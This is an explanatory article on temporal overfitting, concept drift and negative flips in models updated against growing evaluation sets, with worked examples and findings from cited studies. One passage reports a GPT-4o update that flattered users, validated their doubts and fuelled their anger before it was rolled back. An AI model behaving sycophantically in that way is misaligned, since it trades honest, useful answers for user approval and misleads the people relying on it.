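# Temporal overfitting and concept drift in models that are updated repeatedly against a changing evaluation set

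## How a model can score better on its tests and serve its users worse

Developers score each version of a machine-learning model on an evaluation set, a collection of cases with known right answers or grading rules. When a model is in daily use, the set tends to grow, because developers add the failures users run into and require the next version to pass them. The pooled score, the share of all old and new cases that a version passes, can then rise while the model gets worse at most of what people ask of it. The score can also rise while the facts behind the older cases go out of date, so the model gets credit for answers that are no longer right.

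Temporal overfitting occurs when fitting successive versions of a model to the newest cases makes them worse on earlier or future ones. Concept drift occurs when the right output for a given input changes over time. The two can look the same in test scores, because with either one a new version may start failing old cases. Those failures mean the model has got worse if the old answers are still right, but they may be a sign that it has adapted if those answers are out of date.

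### The update loop

The loop begins when a team deploys a model and people start to use it. The team learns of failures through support tickets, bug reports, thumbs-down clicks and flags from an automated grader (a grader is the program, model or person that decides whether an output passes). Much of this feedback is hard to use. For *Zeno*, Cabrera, Fu and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 machine-learning practitioners, 12 of whom worked in teams where customer-service staff passed complaints on to the engineers. The engineers struggled to reproduce these complaints because most were one-off instances or broad descriptions.

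The team turns the failures it can reproduce into test cases. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, then continuing to add tests based on the failures users report. Next the team changes the model, scores the new version on the enlarged test set and applies a release gate, a rule for deciding from the test results whether the new version may replace the old one. If the new version passes, the team releases it, users find new failures, and another round starts. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) describes the same cycle as four phases (define, test, diagnose, fix), which a team repeats at every prompt change or model update. Theorists have proved some results about whether these rounds add up to a better model.

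All 18 practitioners interviewed by Cabrera and colleagues kept updating their models, and updates could cause new failures as well as improvements. An engineer on a chatbot team described a test set so large that, under a rule allowing fewer than five failures, "it became super hard to make progress".

Atreja, White and colleagues (2026), in *Pioneer Agent*, automated the whole update round for small language models. Their system sorts a deployed model's logs into passes and failures, groups the failures by cause and sets aside those that training cannot fix, such as failures caused by a badly designed prompt. It writes new probes to check that each remaining weakness is systematic. Then it retrains the model on corrected failures, similar inputs with different correct answers, and a sample of the older training data. By default, a new version must score at least 96% on the collected failures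 and may fail no more than two cases from a sample that the old version got right. In seven test scenarios the system improved or preserved performance, while plain retraining on everything in the logs lost up to 43 points. The logs were synthetic and deliberately noisy, so the 43-point loss is a bad case and a poor guide to the typical loss.

In each round, the team may retrain the model, reword the prompt or switch to another underlying model. Any of these changes can leave users worse off even when test results are good. In April 2025 OpenAI retrained GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and released a version that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert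 testers had found its behaviour slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy, the habit of pleasing the user at the expense of honest or useful answers. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began to undo it three days later. Its early assessment attributed the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

In April 2026 Anthropic changed how its programming assistant, Claude Code, responded without training the model. It added an instruction to the system prompt (the standing text that a model receives ahead of the user's request) to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100. Weeks of internal testing had shown no regression, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Users were by then complaining about Claude Code, partly because of two unrelated changes,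 so the company investigated by removing lines from the prompt and scoring the results on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it.

The effect of a new underlying model is easier to measure, because a customer can hold everything else constant. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 public test questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each per model. They counted a model as reliably worse on a question only if the pass rate fell by at least 20 points and the fall was statistically significant. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score rose on all three benchmarks. On the instruction-following benchmark it rose by 1.9 points, but GPT-5.5 was reliably better on 11.3% of the questions and reliably worse on 8.3%. They had picked benchmarks that these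 models neither always pass nor always fail, so an easier workload would probably show less change in both directions.

Customers do not always choose when the model they use is updated. One speech-training company in the Zeno interviews needed to detect filler words such as "um" for its product. It switched its transcription from Google to Amazon after a Google update caused the service to stop detecting them.

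### What can change between two scores

Write x for an input and y for the right output. The cases that a model meets in use follow a joint distribution

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x),

where P(x) describes how often each input arrives and P(y | x) describes which output is right for it. Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. Concept drift is a change in P(y | x).

When an online shop starts selling abroad, its customer service assistant gets more questions about customs duties. This is covariate shift, because the mix of questions changes but the right answer to each stays the same. If the shop then cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, a customer who asks whether she can return something after three weeks should get a different answer than she would have last year, even if she words the question the same way. This is concept drift, and a test case that still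 uses last year's answer now marks the wrong answer as correct. Some writers use "concept drift" more loosely, for any change in the data that makes a model less accurate. Some drift detectors, which are statistical alarms, monitor only the error rate, which either kind of change can raise.

Scores also change for reasons unrelated to changes in the world. Forgetting is the loss of an ability that a model had before its developers trained it on something new. Adaptive overfitting is the inflation of a score that occurs when developers use earlier results on the same test data to guide later changes to the model. For example, a developer who tries forty prompts on the same cases and keeps the best one has partly selected for luck on those cases, even if the model never trained on them.

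A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, give an example from the step between two open models, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. The benchmark question was which animal is the loudest on Earth. The older model gave the expected answer, the blue whale, and the newer one chose the howler monkey, although its average accuracy across their tasks was about four points higher. The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version gets wrong:

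NFR = P(new wrong | old right).

Some studies divide by all cases instead, which gives a smaller number.

A negative flip can have several causes. One is forgetting. The Claude Code instruction did not change any model's weights, so whatever it broke was not forgotten in this sense. Another cause is a stale answer key, as when a version that has learned the shop's 14-day rule fails last year's test. Chance can also cause a flip if a model's answers vary from run to run. A team can't rely on finding flips among the cases on which the old model was unsure. Sheng and Lu found that flips clustered there on multiple-choice questions, but the link was weaker in mathematics and weaker still in code.

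"Temporal overfitting" has an older meaning in time-series modelling, where it refers to a different problem. In *The temporal overfitting problem with applications in wind power curve modeling*, Prakash, Tuo and Ding (2020) predicted a wind turbine's power output from wind and weather. They split a year of readings from 2015 at random into training and test sets. Their model's error was 30% lower than that of the wind company's own simple method on the 2015 test set, but 5% higher on data from the first half of 2016. The readings were autocorrelated, meaning that each resembled its neighbours in time, so the random split put near-copies of the test readings into the training data. A model could therefore learn the peculiarities of particular weeks in 2015 and still test well.

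That problem concerns a single model and requires autocorrelated data. From here on, "temporal overfitting" means a problem that develops over a sequence of model versions. It can arise even when every case is independent of the others, because the pressure to overfit comes from which cases developers add and when they add them. In both problems, the test is too close in time to what it tests.

### A thousand old cases and two hundred new ones

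An invented example shows how far a model's test score can diverge from how well it serves its users. A team launches a model with 1,000 test cases that resemble its traffic, and the model passes 950. Users then start sending a new kind of request that the model handles badly, and the team adds 200 of these failures to the test set. The old model fails all 200, because the team chose only cases it had failed, so it scores 950 out of 1,200, or 79.2%, on the enlarged set. The team then builds a new version that passes 900 of the launch cases and 180 of the added ones. Its score is 1,080 out of 1,200, or 90.0%, an apparent gain of almost eleven points.

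Suppose now that the new kind of request makes up 2% of traffic and that the launch cases represent the other 98%. Accuracy in use is then

old model: 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0 = 93.1%

new model: 0.98 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 90.0%

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 launch cases | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| 200 added failures | 0% | 90.0% |
| Pooled score on 1,200 cases | 79.2% | 90.0% |
| Accuracy in use | 93.1% | 90.0% |

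Failures in use rose by nearly half, from 6.9% of requests to 10.0%. All the launch answers are still right, so there is no concept drift. The arrival of the new requests is covariate shift, and the lost launch cases are temporal overfitting.

The net loss on the launch cases is 50, but the number of negative flips may be higher. If the new version passed all 50 launch cases that the old one failed, it must have failed 100 that the old one passed to end up at 900. The negative flip rate is therefore between 5.3% and 10.5%, and only a case-by-case comparison can give the exact figure.

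Whether the update was a mistake depends on how common the new requests are. If they make up a share q of traffic, the old model's accuracy is 0.95 × (1 − q) and the new model's is 0.90 for any q. The two are equal at q = 5.3%, so the update helps users on average if q is higher and hurts them if it is lower. The new requests make up 16.7% of the evaluation set, but that share reflects how many failures the team happened to collect.

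### Two ways in which collected failures mislead

The obvious distortion in the example is that the added failures make up a sixth of the set but represent only a fiftieth of the traffic. A team can correct for this by scoring each slice (a part of the set whose cases share some property) separately and weighting the results by each slice's share of traffic, if it knows those shares. Complaints are a poor substitute for traffic data. Anthropic describes user feedback as sparse, self-selected and skewed toward severe problems, so a kind of failure that draws many complaints may still be rare.

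Reweighting still leaves the old model with a score of zero on the new requests, and that zero comes from how the test examples were selected. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that if a model makes any errors at all, somebody can assemble a test set on which it scores zero, and that absolute scores on such a set are meaningless as measures of what the model can do. In the example, the old model may well have handled 40% of the new requests correctly, but nobody collected those successes. If so, its accuracy in use was 93.9%, and the update lowered accuracy by 3.9 points instead of 3.1. If the new version handles 90% of the new requests correctly, they would have to exceed about 9% of traffic for the update to improve overall accuracy.

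The same selection biases comparisons between models. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered evaluation data against 18 models in turn, keeping the cases that were hard for each. The resulting model rankings could be unstable and depended heavily on which model was used for filtering. In smaller experiments on two datasets that people had written to defeat a particular model, that model did disproportionately badly. In an update loop, the failures always come from the old version, so a new version that is no better overall but makes different mistakes will beat it on them. The filtering also favoured cases on which human annotators disagreed, which suggests that a set of collected failures may contain a disproportionate number of cases with doubtful answer keys.

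The other distortion comes from chance. Language models often answer the same request differently on different runs, and a team that collects whatever failed once will collect some bad luck. On a second run part of that bad luck goes away, with no change to the model. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Let p be the chance that the model passes a given case on a single run, and suppose that runs are independent. Among the cases that failed once, the expected pass rate on a rerun of the same model is

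E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p],

where E is the average over all requests. The expression is zero only if every case that can fail always fails. Imagine 10,000 requests, of which 9,000 always pass, 200 always fail and 800 pass three times out of four. One run yields about 400 failures, half of them from the unsteady group. Rerun those 400 on the unchanged model and about 150 will pass, so the score on the collected failures climbs from 0 to 37.5%.

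About 150 of the 9,600 requests that passed the first time will fail on the rerun. Across all traffic, these offset the 150 earlier failures that now pass. A team that reruns only its collected failures will see the 150 new passes but miss the new failures.

Real systems can be less steady than this. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents (programs in which a language model writes and runs code over many steps), ran one agent five times without changing anything. Of 32 test points, 15 passed every time, one failed every time and 16 varied. Each of those 16 failed at least once, so at least three quarters of all the failures were on points the agent passed in another run. The overall quality index barely changed between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale of 100. The model was a mid-range one, chosen because it could finish many tasks but was inconsistent enough to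 show the variation. A stronger model would probably vary on fewer than half the points.

Xu and Wu also checked whether apparent repairs were reliable. They drew one run at random for each question and model, and across their comparisons found 221 cases in which the older model failed and the newer one passed. When they judged those cases on all 50 runs, 120 were reliable improvements, 66 were inconclusive and 25 showed no practical difference. In the other 10, the newer model was reliably worse than the older one at the question it had seemed to fix.

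Chance can affect overall scores as well as single cases. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on a software repair benchmark and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Many reported improvements are no larger than that. Rerunning the old version alongside the new one, several times each, exposes most of this effect. The fresh probes in the system by Atreja and colleagues serve the same purpose before any retraining starts.

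People who run or study such loops disagree about how to respond. Some would turn every production failure into a permanent test, because a fault that has occurred once can come back unnoticed. Others judge an update first by what it breaks, and would accept slower repairs to keep negative flips rare. Where the world changes quickly, a third group would train and test on recent cases and retire old ones, because a test with an outdated answer pushes the model toward that answer. A fourth view, from statistics, is that developers should limit how much they learn from test results, because each look at them makes the next score a little less trustworthy.

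## The case for turning every production failure into a permanent test

Programmers were turning bugs into tests long before language models existed. The developers of SQLite, a widely deployed database library, do not consider a reported bug fixed until they have added test cases that would expose it. This rule has given them thousands of tests that guard against old bugs returning in later versions.

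Machine-learning teams already turn production failures into tests. For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 engineers who keep models running in production. Ten described studying live failures and updating their validation data to prevent similar ones. On one team, every failed prediction goes into a queue that three people work through once a week, and analysts then collect more cases like those in the queue. Another engineer said that academic researchers evaluate on fixed data, whereas "most industry methods change their datasets".

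### What real failures offer

Users do things that developers don't think of when they invent test cases. Anthropic advises teams with a live product to look for tests in the bug tracker and the support queue, starting with the failures that affect users most, so that the tests reflect actual use. Melnyk and Dai (2026), who build testing tools at Google, call each production failure "a ready-made test case" in *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent*. They treat simulated users as a way to get started before real traffic arrives.

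In one demonstration, a travel-planning agent had to handle users who changed their dates, hotel or party size partway through a conversation. In 25 simulated conversations, it ignored 21% of the changes. In three of the four failures, it stored the new value correctly but gave the user the old one, so the plan read well and the error was easy to miss. Adding three sentences to the agent's instructions reduced the rate to 5%, although with so few failures that is a difference of about three conversations. Simulated users exposed this problem, so good test cases can come from simulation as well as real traffic.

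Supporters also argue that a test set that never changes eventually stops showing improvement. Once an agent passes every solvable task in the set, its score can fall but not rise, a condition known as saturation. According to Anthropic, the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests asked for code in one attempt, while the model's gains were on longer, more complex tasks. OpenAI ran into saturation with its safety tests. It wrote in the GPT-5 system card, which reports the model's safety results, that recent models performed almost perfectly on its standard set of requests for disallowed content. It planned to stop publishing that set and share a harder one based on production conversations instead.

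### Capability suites and regression suites

Anthropic's guide, published in January 2026, gives the most detailed account of how to run such a test set. It draws on the company's own products and those of its customers, but reports no controlled comparison between teams that follow the advice and teams that don't.

The guide's 20 to 50 starting tasks are enough at first because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. With 50 tasks and a pass rate of one half, the score has a standard error of about 7 points, so a new prompt that lifts the pass rate from 40% to 70% will stand out but a 2-point gain will not. A more mature agent therefore needs more tasks, or harder ones. For language benchmarks, Bowman and Dahl (2021) estimate in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that detecting a rise from 80% to 81% takes a few thousand examples, and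 detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many.

Anthropic divides the tests into two suites. A capability suite contains tasks the agent struggles with, so its pass rate should start low and leave the team room to improve the agent. A regression suite contains tasks the agent already handles, so its pass rate should stay near 100%, and any drop is a sign that something has broken. When the agent passes nearly all of a capability suite, those tasks can "graduate" to the regression suite, which the team runs continuously.

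Suppose an online shop's assistant answers only 10 of 40 questions about customs duties correctly. The team adds the 40 questions to its capability suite. Several versions later, the assistant answers 39 correctly, and the team moves the questions to the regression suite. From then on, a drop to 34 is a reason to hold the release, even though 34 would have been progress while the assistant was still improving from 10.

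This arrangement applies SQLite's rule to systems whose behavior varies between runs. A fixed bug in a database normally stays fixed until someone changes the code, but an agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task will pass three in a row only 42% of the time. One pass after a fix is therefore weak evidence that the fix works. Anthropic recommends several trials per task, and suggests measuring how often all of them succeed for products where users expect consistent quality.

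The guide also warns that one-sided tests produce one-sided optimisation. If a team tests only whether an agent searches the web when it should, the agent may end up searching for almost everything. Anthropic met this problem when it built web search for its Claude assistant. The team wrote tests for questions that need a search, such as today's weather, and for questions the model can answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Getting the balance right took many rounds of changes to the prompts and the tests.

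Collected failures are especially likely to be one-sided. A user who gets an outdated answer may complain that the assistant did not search, but few users report that it was right not to search. If a team adds only complaints to its tests, every new case may push the model in the same direction.

### The moving target in research

Researchers proposed a version of this idea before it became common advice for product teams. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) called for a "moving target" to replace benchmarks that saturate. The task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. People wrote statements to fool the current model. The researchers then trained a stronger model, partly on the new examples, and asked people to fool that one, for three rounds in all. Models that scored above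 90% on older inference benchmarks scored no higher than 50% on the second and third rounds.

In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned the procedure into a public web platform and added question answering, sentiment analysis and hate-speech detection. They pointed out that models had saturated GLUE, a popular set of language tests, within a year of its release. On Dynabench, other people checked the examples that fooled a model, which made the data more expensive, at about $1.00 per inference example compared with $0.50 and $0.64 per validated example in two older datasets. Kiela and colleagues expected a harder benchmark to last longer and repay the cost.

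They also foresaw cyclical "progress", in which annotators concentrate on one weakness and improved models forget what mattered in earlier rounds. To counter this, they proposed scoring each model on every round so far and on any good fixed test set, perhaps giving older rounds less weight. Later experiments on whether such rounds keep improving a model have had mixed results.

Bowman and Dahl opposed building test sets from model failures. A test set made only from one model's failures can leave out skills that the task requires but that this model has already mastered. It can also reward a new model for making different errors instead of fewer. They wanted larger, carefully checked tests that cover the full range of a task. Their argument concerns benchmarks that compare many models for scientific purposes. A product team can accept a narrower test if it only wants to know whether a known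 fault has returned, but the objection applies if the team treats the pass rate on old failures as a measure of overall quality.

### A record of past failures

tianpan.co's *The Eval Set Is a Lagging Indicator*, an engineer's blog post, describes how the selection works in a company. A failure becomes a test only if it has happened in production, someone has noticed it, and someone has thought it important enough to write up. Slow declines and rare faults tend to drop out along the way. The result is a sample of "the failure history", and a pass rate of 98% means that few known failures have come back. The post presents no measurements, but its point about model changes follows from the selection. Swapping the underlying model can alter formatting, refusals and tone all at once, and a suite of past incidents covers only the behaviours that happened to break before.

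Old incidents are also more useful as tests if the same faults return. The engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed described mostly one-off bugs. One had forgotten to drop apostrophes and other special characters, and another found that the value used to fill in missing data had become corrupted. A test for either bug would catch it if it came back but would do little to catch a different one.

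OpenAI is similarly cautious about its own failure-based tests. It built its Production Benchmarks around cases in which existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and it warns that error rates on them are "not representative of average production traffic". OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers challenging and representative prompts in separate sections. For factual accuracy, the company tested GPT-5.5 on conversations in which users had flagged a false statement, and found the model's individual claims 23% more likely to be correct. The blogger thezvi noted in *GPT 5.5* that such a test should give any new model a small edge, so some of the 23% may come from the choice of conversations.

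### When the suite outgrows the team

Ten of the 18 practitioners in the Zeno interviews built test sets to check how common a suspected failure was. They called these "golden test sets", "regression tests" or "dynamic benchmarks". Cabrera and colleagues report that none of the ten used a standard framework. A voice-assistant company, for instance, kept lists of common typing errors with valid outputs and checked them before each release. It also ran an internal website where anybody could add an input and the output they expected.

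Contributions like these are easy to make, and they accumulate, which is how the chatbot team with its rule of fewer than five failures got stuck. Four failures mean a pass rate of 96% with 100 tests, but 99.8% with 2,000. The gate gets stricter with every added test, even if nobody has decided that the product should meet a higher standard, and a larger suite also raises more false alarms. Limiting the percentage of failures would stop the automatic tightening, but it would also let more old bugs back in as the suite grew, which the permanent tests were supposed to prevent.

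Only one engineer described this problem, and the interviews do not show how many teams share it. But teams also struggle to keep up with the failures themselves, so in practice they can turn only the ones they have time for into tests. Ten of the engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed had a central queue of production bugs. It was often too long to clear in time, so they tagged the bugs by priority. One looked into the queue only for "systematic mistakes for a large number of customers".

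### Tests that lock a fault in

A permanent test can preserve a fault if its writer assumes that the system's current behavior is correct. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) measures how often this happens when a language model writes tests for ordinary software.

The study used 145 accepted pull requests (proposed code changes) from three Python libraries: SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. The researchers put small artificial faults into the affected code, for example by altering a comparison or a constant. They kept only the faults that the project's own tests missed and that a language model could write a test to detect. They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the code from before the change and the faulty code from after it, and asked for a test of the changed lines. The model never saw the correct version. It could revise its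 test for up to six turns, until the test passed on the faulty code. The researchers then ran each test on both the faulty and the correct code.

| What the generated test did | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on the faulty code, failed on the correct code | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Failed on the faulty code, passed on the correct code | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passed on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
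| Failed on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

The top row contains the tests that treat faulty behavior as correct. In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call produced an error. The generated test required that error and would have failed once somebody fixed the code. The second row contains the tests that caught the fault. Most test-writing tools would have discarded these because they keep only tests that pass on the current code.

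Charoosaei and colleagues followed 2,480 of the bad tests through up to 49 later pull requests. At the end, between 83% and 91% of the tests, depending on the project, still enforced their faults. Most of the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the faulty code, and only seven tests ever began to detect the fault.

These figures do not apply to every regression suite. The faults were artificial, the simulated developer accepted each test without reading it, and the study used a small model. The percentages are also for faults that the existing tests had missed, which are harder to catch than faults in general.

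A test based on a user's complaint is safer in one respect, because it starts from an output that somebody has called wrong. But the test's expected answer can still be wrong if it comes from the system under test. For example, the automated update system by Atreja and colleagues builds its regression set from production outputs that a person or an automated judge has passed. If the judge passes a wrong answer, any later update that corrects it could fail the regression test.

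### Which tests to admit and which to retire

Supporters of permanent tests respond to these problems mainly with rules about what belongs in the suite. They recommend including balanced cases to offset one-sided complaints, and reviewing each case before adding it to catch faulty tests. Anthropic's standard is that two subject experts working separately should reach the same verdict on whether an output passes. The team should also write a reference solution that passes every grader, to prove the task is possible. If a strong model fails a task in all of many attempts, the fault is more likely to be in the task than in the model.

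Faulty tests can make a model look worse than it is. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing the results of research papers. A researcher found ambiguous instructions, tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected 96.12 because the reference answer was 96.124991. After the team fixed the bugs and gave the model a less restrictive setup, the score rose to 95%. A faulty test can do more harm in a permanent suite than in a benchmark, because developers may change the product to pass it.

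Atreja and colleagues require each failure in a collection to be a confirmed error with a corrected output and enough recorded detail to test it again later. The collection must also cover at least three kinds of failure. For generated tests, Charoosaei and colleagues advise reviewers to compare the expected result with the specification or the description of the change, since the current output may be wrong.

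Reproducing the failure can be the hardest condition to meet, particularly with agents that take many steps. *Chronicle* (2026) proposes recording the original run and replaying it with one part live, such as the code that issues a refund, while every other part returns its recorded result. On six recorded failures, the replay tests flagged every unfixed version and accepted the fixed ones. A full replay makes no call to the model and gave identical results across 20 repetitions. However, a replay with recorded model answers can test only the code around the model, not whether a new model would answer better.

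Supporters disagree about how long to keep a test. Kiela and colleagues compare dropping old rounds to throwing away software tests because new ones exist. A post on tianpan.co recommends giving each case an expiry date, after which the team must check it against the current product or remove it. The post also suggests labelling each case as guarding against a known failure or exploring for an unknown one, and reporting the share of each. SQLite's developers rerun only a few thousand of the billions of odd inputs that automated tools have tried on the software, but they always include the ones that exposed a real bug.

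The two positions conflict less than they seem to if the requirement is permanent but the wording of the test can change. The shop that shortened its return period still needs its assistant to state the period correctly, so the test stays and its expected answer changes. If the shop stops accepting returns by post, it can delete the tests about postage labels. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) treats outputs similarly. It proposes a frozen suite of core workflows and earlier failures, which the team reruns whenever the model, the prompts or the underlying documents change significantly. It allows the wording of answers to change between versions, as long as there are no new factual errors, weaker refusals or leaks of sensitive data.

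None of these rules makes a collection of failures resemble current use, so many supporters also keep a sample of ordinary traffic. For every 100 failures, Atreja and colleagues add 30 to 100 passing cases from production, spread across the different kinds of request. Because the old model passed all of these cases, they can show where the new version got worse but not how good either version is overall. Measuring overall accuracy requires a random sample of all requests. If a model is right 93% of the time, a sample of 1,000 will usually put its accuracy within 1.6 percentage points of the true figure.

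Grading them is the expensive part. One team in the interviews by Shankar and colleagues hired freelancers to label about 20 cases a day by hand. At that pace, 1,000 requests would take 50 days. A week's work would cover 140 requests and give a margin of error of about 4 points either way, which is too wide to reliably detect the three-point loss in the earlier example of a thousand old cases and two hundred new ones.

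## The case for protecting old behaviour during every update

A team can learn more from a small sample of requests by running the old and new versions on the same requests and checking which answers changed from right to wrong. Some researchers would make this comparison the main test of an update. They think a new version should keep nearly everything the old one got right, even if its average score is higher.

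The case for protecting old behaviour is that people build habits and software around what already works. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, give the example of a voice assistant that suddenly misclassifies a query its users make often. Users who rely on that query will notice at once, but they may not notice when an update fixes a query that never worked, because they may have stopped trying it.

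Average accuracy hides such losses because newly correct answers offset them. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, 2026) compared ways to get a visual question-answering model to decline unanswerable questions. With one method, accuracy on 5,626 answerable questions fell by only 0.37 percentage points, a net loss of 21 correct answers, although the model had lost 62 correct answers and gained 41 others.

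### How many correct answers an update loses

Sheng and Lu measured negative flips, where a new model gets wrong a question its predecessor got right, between five pairs of successive open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. Every new version had some on all six benchmarks. The lowest rate was 2.6% (31 of 1,196), from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 on grade-school mathematics. The highest was 55.2% (248 of 449), between two Mistral versions on harder mathematics, although the newer Mistral scored 1.8 points higher overall. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the rate was between 24.7% and 29.3% for all five pairs, while the change in accuracy ranged from a fall of 0.6 points to a rise of 14.2.

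The high rates are partly due to the old models' low accuracy. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options each, accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing. If both versions answered independently at random, the new version would miss three quarters of the questions the old one got right. The actual rates were 29% to 47%. A product that people rely on is more like Qwen2.5 on grade-school mathematics, where the old model was right about nine times in ten and the new one got few of those questions wrong.

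Language models are also used as graders, and an update can change the grades they give. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive models grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3, and compared the grades with human ones. They used the same two prompts for every model. One asks for the grade directly, and the other has the model check the passage against a list of questions first. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash, regressions came to 4.8% with the direct prompt and 11.5% with the question list, although overall agreement with the human grades rose with both.

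Yu and colleagues describe such regression figures as shares of the older model's correct grades, but their other results show that the figures must be shares of all grades. From GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, agreement with humans under the direct prompt fell from 56% to 36% on one dataset and from 60% to 39% on the other. The new model must therefore have lost more than a third of the old model's correct grades, which is more than the reported regression of 28.0%. If the two Gemini figures are shares of all grades, they equal about 11% and 23% of the older model's correct grades.

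With the direct prompt, regressions in newer Gemini models most often happened because the model focused on one keyword or detail and missed the passage's overall relevance. With the list of questions, 18% of regressions were cases in which the model reasoned correctly but gave a grade that contradicted its reasoning. Gemini 3.8 Flash assigned these causes, and the researchers checked 50 of the assignments by hand. Smaller updates caused fewer regressions. From Gemini 3.7 to 3.8 Flash, only 2.3% of grades under the direct prompt went from right to wrong.

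### Losses in search and in code

Many assistants look up documents before they answer, and a team may replace the search component without changing the language model. Irankhah and Arif (2026), in *RAGFlip*, replaced BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, with three neural retrievers on three collections of questions. They counted a query as served if at least one relevant passage appeared among the top results. Every replacement served more queries overall but lost some that BM25 had served. These losses were 8.6% to 37.5% of BM25's successes when only the top result counted, and 1.9% to 12.4% when the top ten counted.

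One of the retrievers, E5, raised the number of queries served on the Natural Questions collection from 1,600 to 2,959. It fixed 1,422 failures and broke 63 successes, which is a very good result when judged by the average. Irankhah and Arif also adjusted single settings within BM25, which broke 20 or 23 of the same 1,600 successes. Even minor adjustments cause some negative flips, so requiring none would block almost any change.

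Losing a passage in retrieval does not always make the final answer worse. On one collection, the researchers compared a language model's answers using the passages retrieved before and after the switch. Only 15% to 21% of the retrieval flips turned a right answer into a wrong one. In most of the other cases, the model had already answered wrongly with the old passages. Counting flips in one component will therefore overstate the harm to users, at least in a system that often fails anyway.

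Coding agents offer a different kind of evidence, because each request updates a program rather than a model. For *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) turned the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests. An agent handled each request in a new conversation, starting from the code it had left after the previous one, and hidden tests checked both the new behaviour and the old. On average, the ten models completed 95% of requests when given them individually, but only 51% of the chains.

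In 23% to 43% of the chains, depending on the model, a later request broke a test that had passed. If every request had the same independent chance of breaking something, that chance would be 1.3% to 2.8% per request. For nine of the ten models, requests failed most often because the agent broke behaviour unrelated to the request.

The losses also compounded. The agents eventually fixed only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed, and requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from working code. This was partly because hard requests tend to follow one another, but the same requests also failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when the agent started from the developers' own code.

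After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta then told the agents that verification had failed and gave them one chance to repair the code. Chain completion rose by 1 to 22 points, but the share of chains with a broken test also rose, by 3 to 9 points, because the repairs broke tests. That is a reason to check old behaviour after a fix as well as after a new feature. Another agent could not do this checking. When the models reviewed matched pairs of correct and faulty code, they told the two apart in only 4% to 19% of pairs.

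| Study | What changed | Loss | Counted out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheng and Lu | Open language models, five version steps | 2.6–55.2% | Cases the old model got right |
| Yu and colleagues | Grader, Gemini 2.5 to 3.5 Flash | 4.8% and 11.5% | All cases |
| Irankhah and Arif | Keyword search to neural search, top result | 8.6–37.5% | Queries the old search served |
| Irankhah and Arif | The same, top ten results | 1.9–12.4% | Queries the old search served |
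| Cuadron and Gupta | Program code, 20 requests in a row | 23–43% | Chains in which any passing test broke |

These rates measure different things, and some of the flips would disappear on a rerun. Even so, each shows that updates which improve the average usually break some of what worked before.

### A cap on negative flips

The view has a simple mathematical form, which Zhang traces to earlier work by Xie and colleagues. Among all candidate new versions f, choose the one that solves

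minimise E[loss(f(x), y)]

subject to P(f wrong | old version right) ≤ ε.

The first line minimizes average loss on current data, as in ordinary training. The second limits the negative flip rate to at most ε, which the team chooses. Setting ε to zero forbids all negative flips, and setting it to one removes the constraint.

In the earlier example of a thousand old cases and two hundred new ones, the new version lost between 5.3% and 10.5% of the old version's correct answers. With ε at 2%, the team could accept at most 19 flips out of 950, so it would have to reject that version. This would be true even if the new kind of request grew to a tenth of traffic, when the update would help users on average. Supporters of this view, unlike those who judge updates by average accuracy, would give up some total accuracy to keep what already works.

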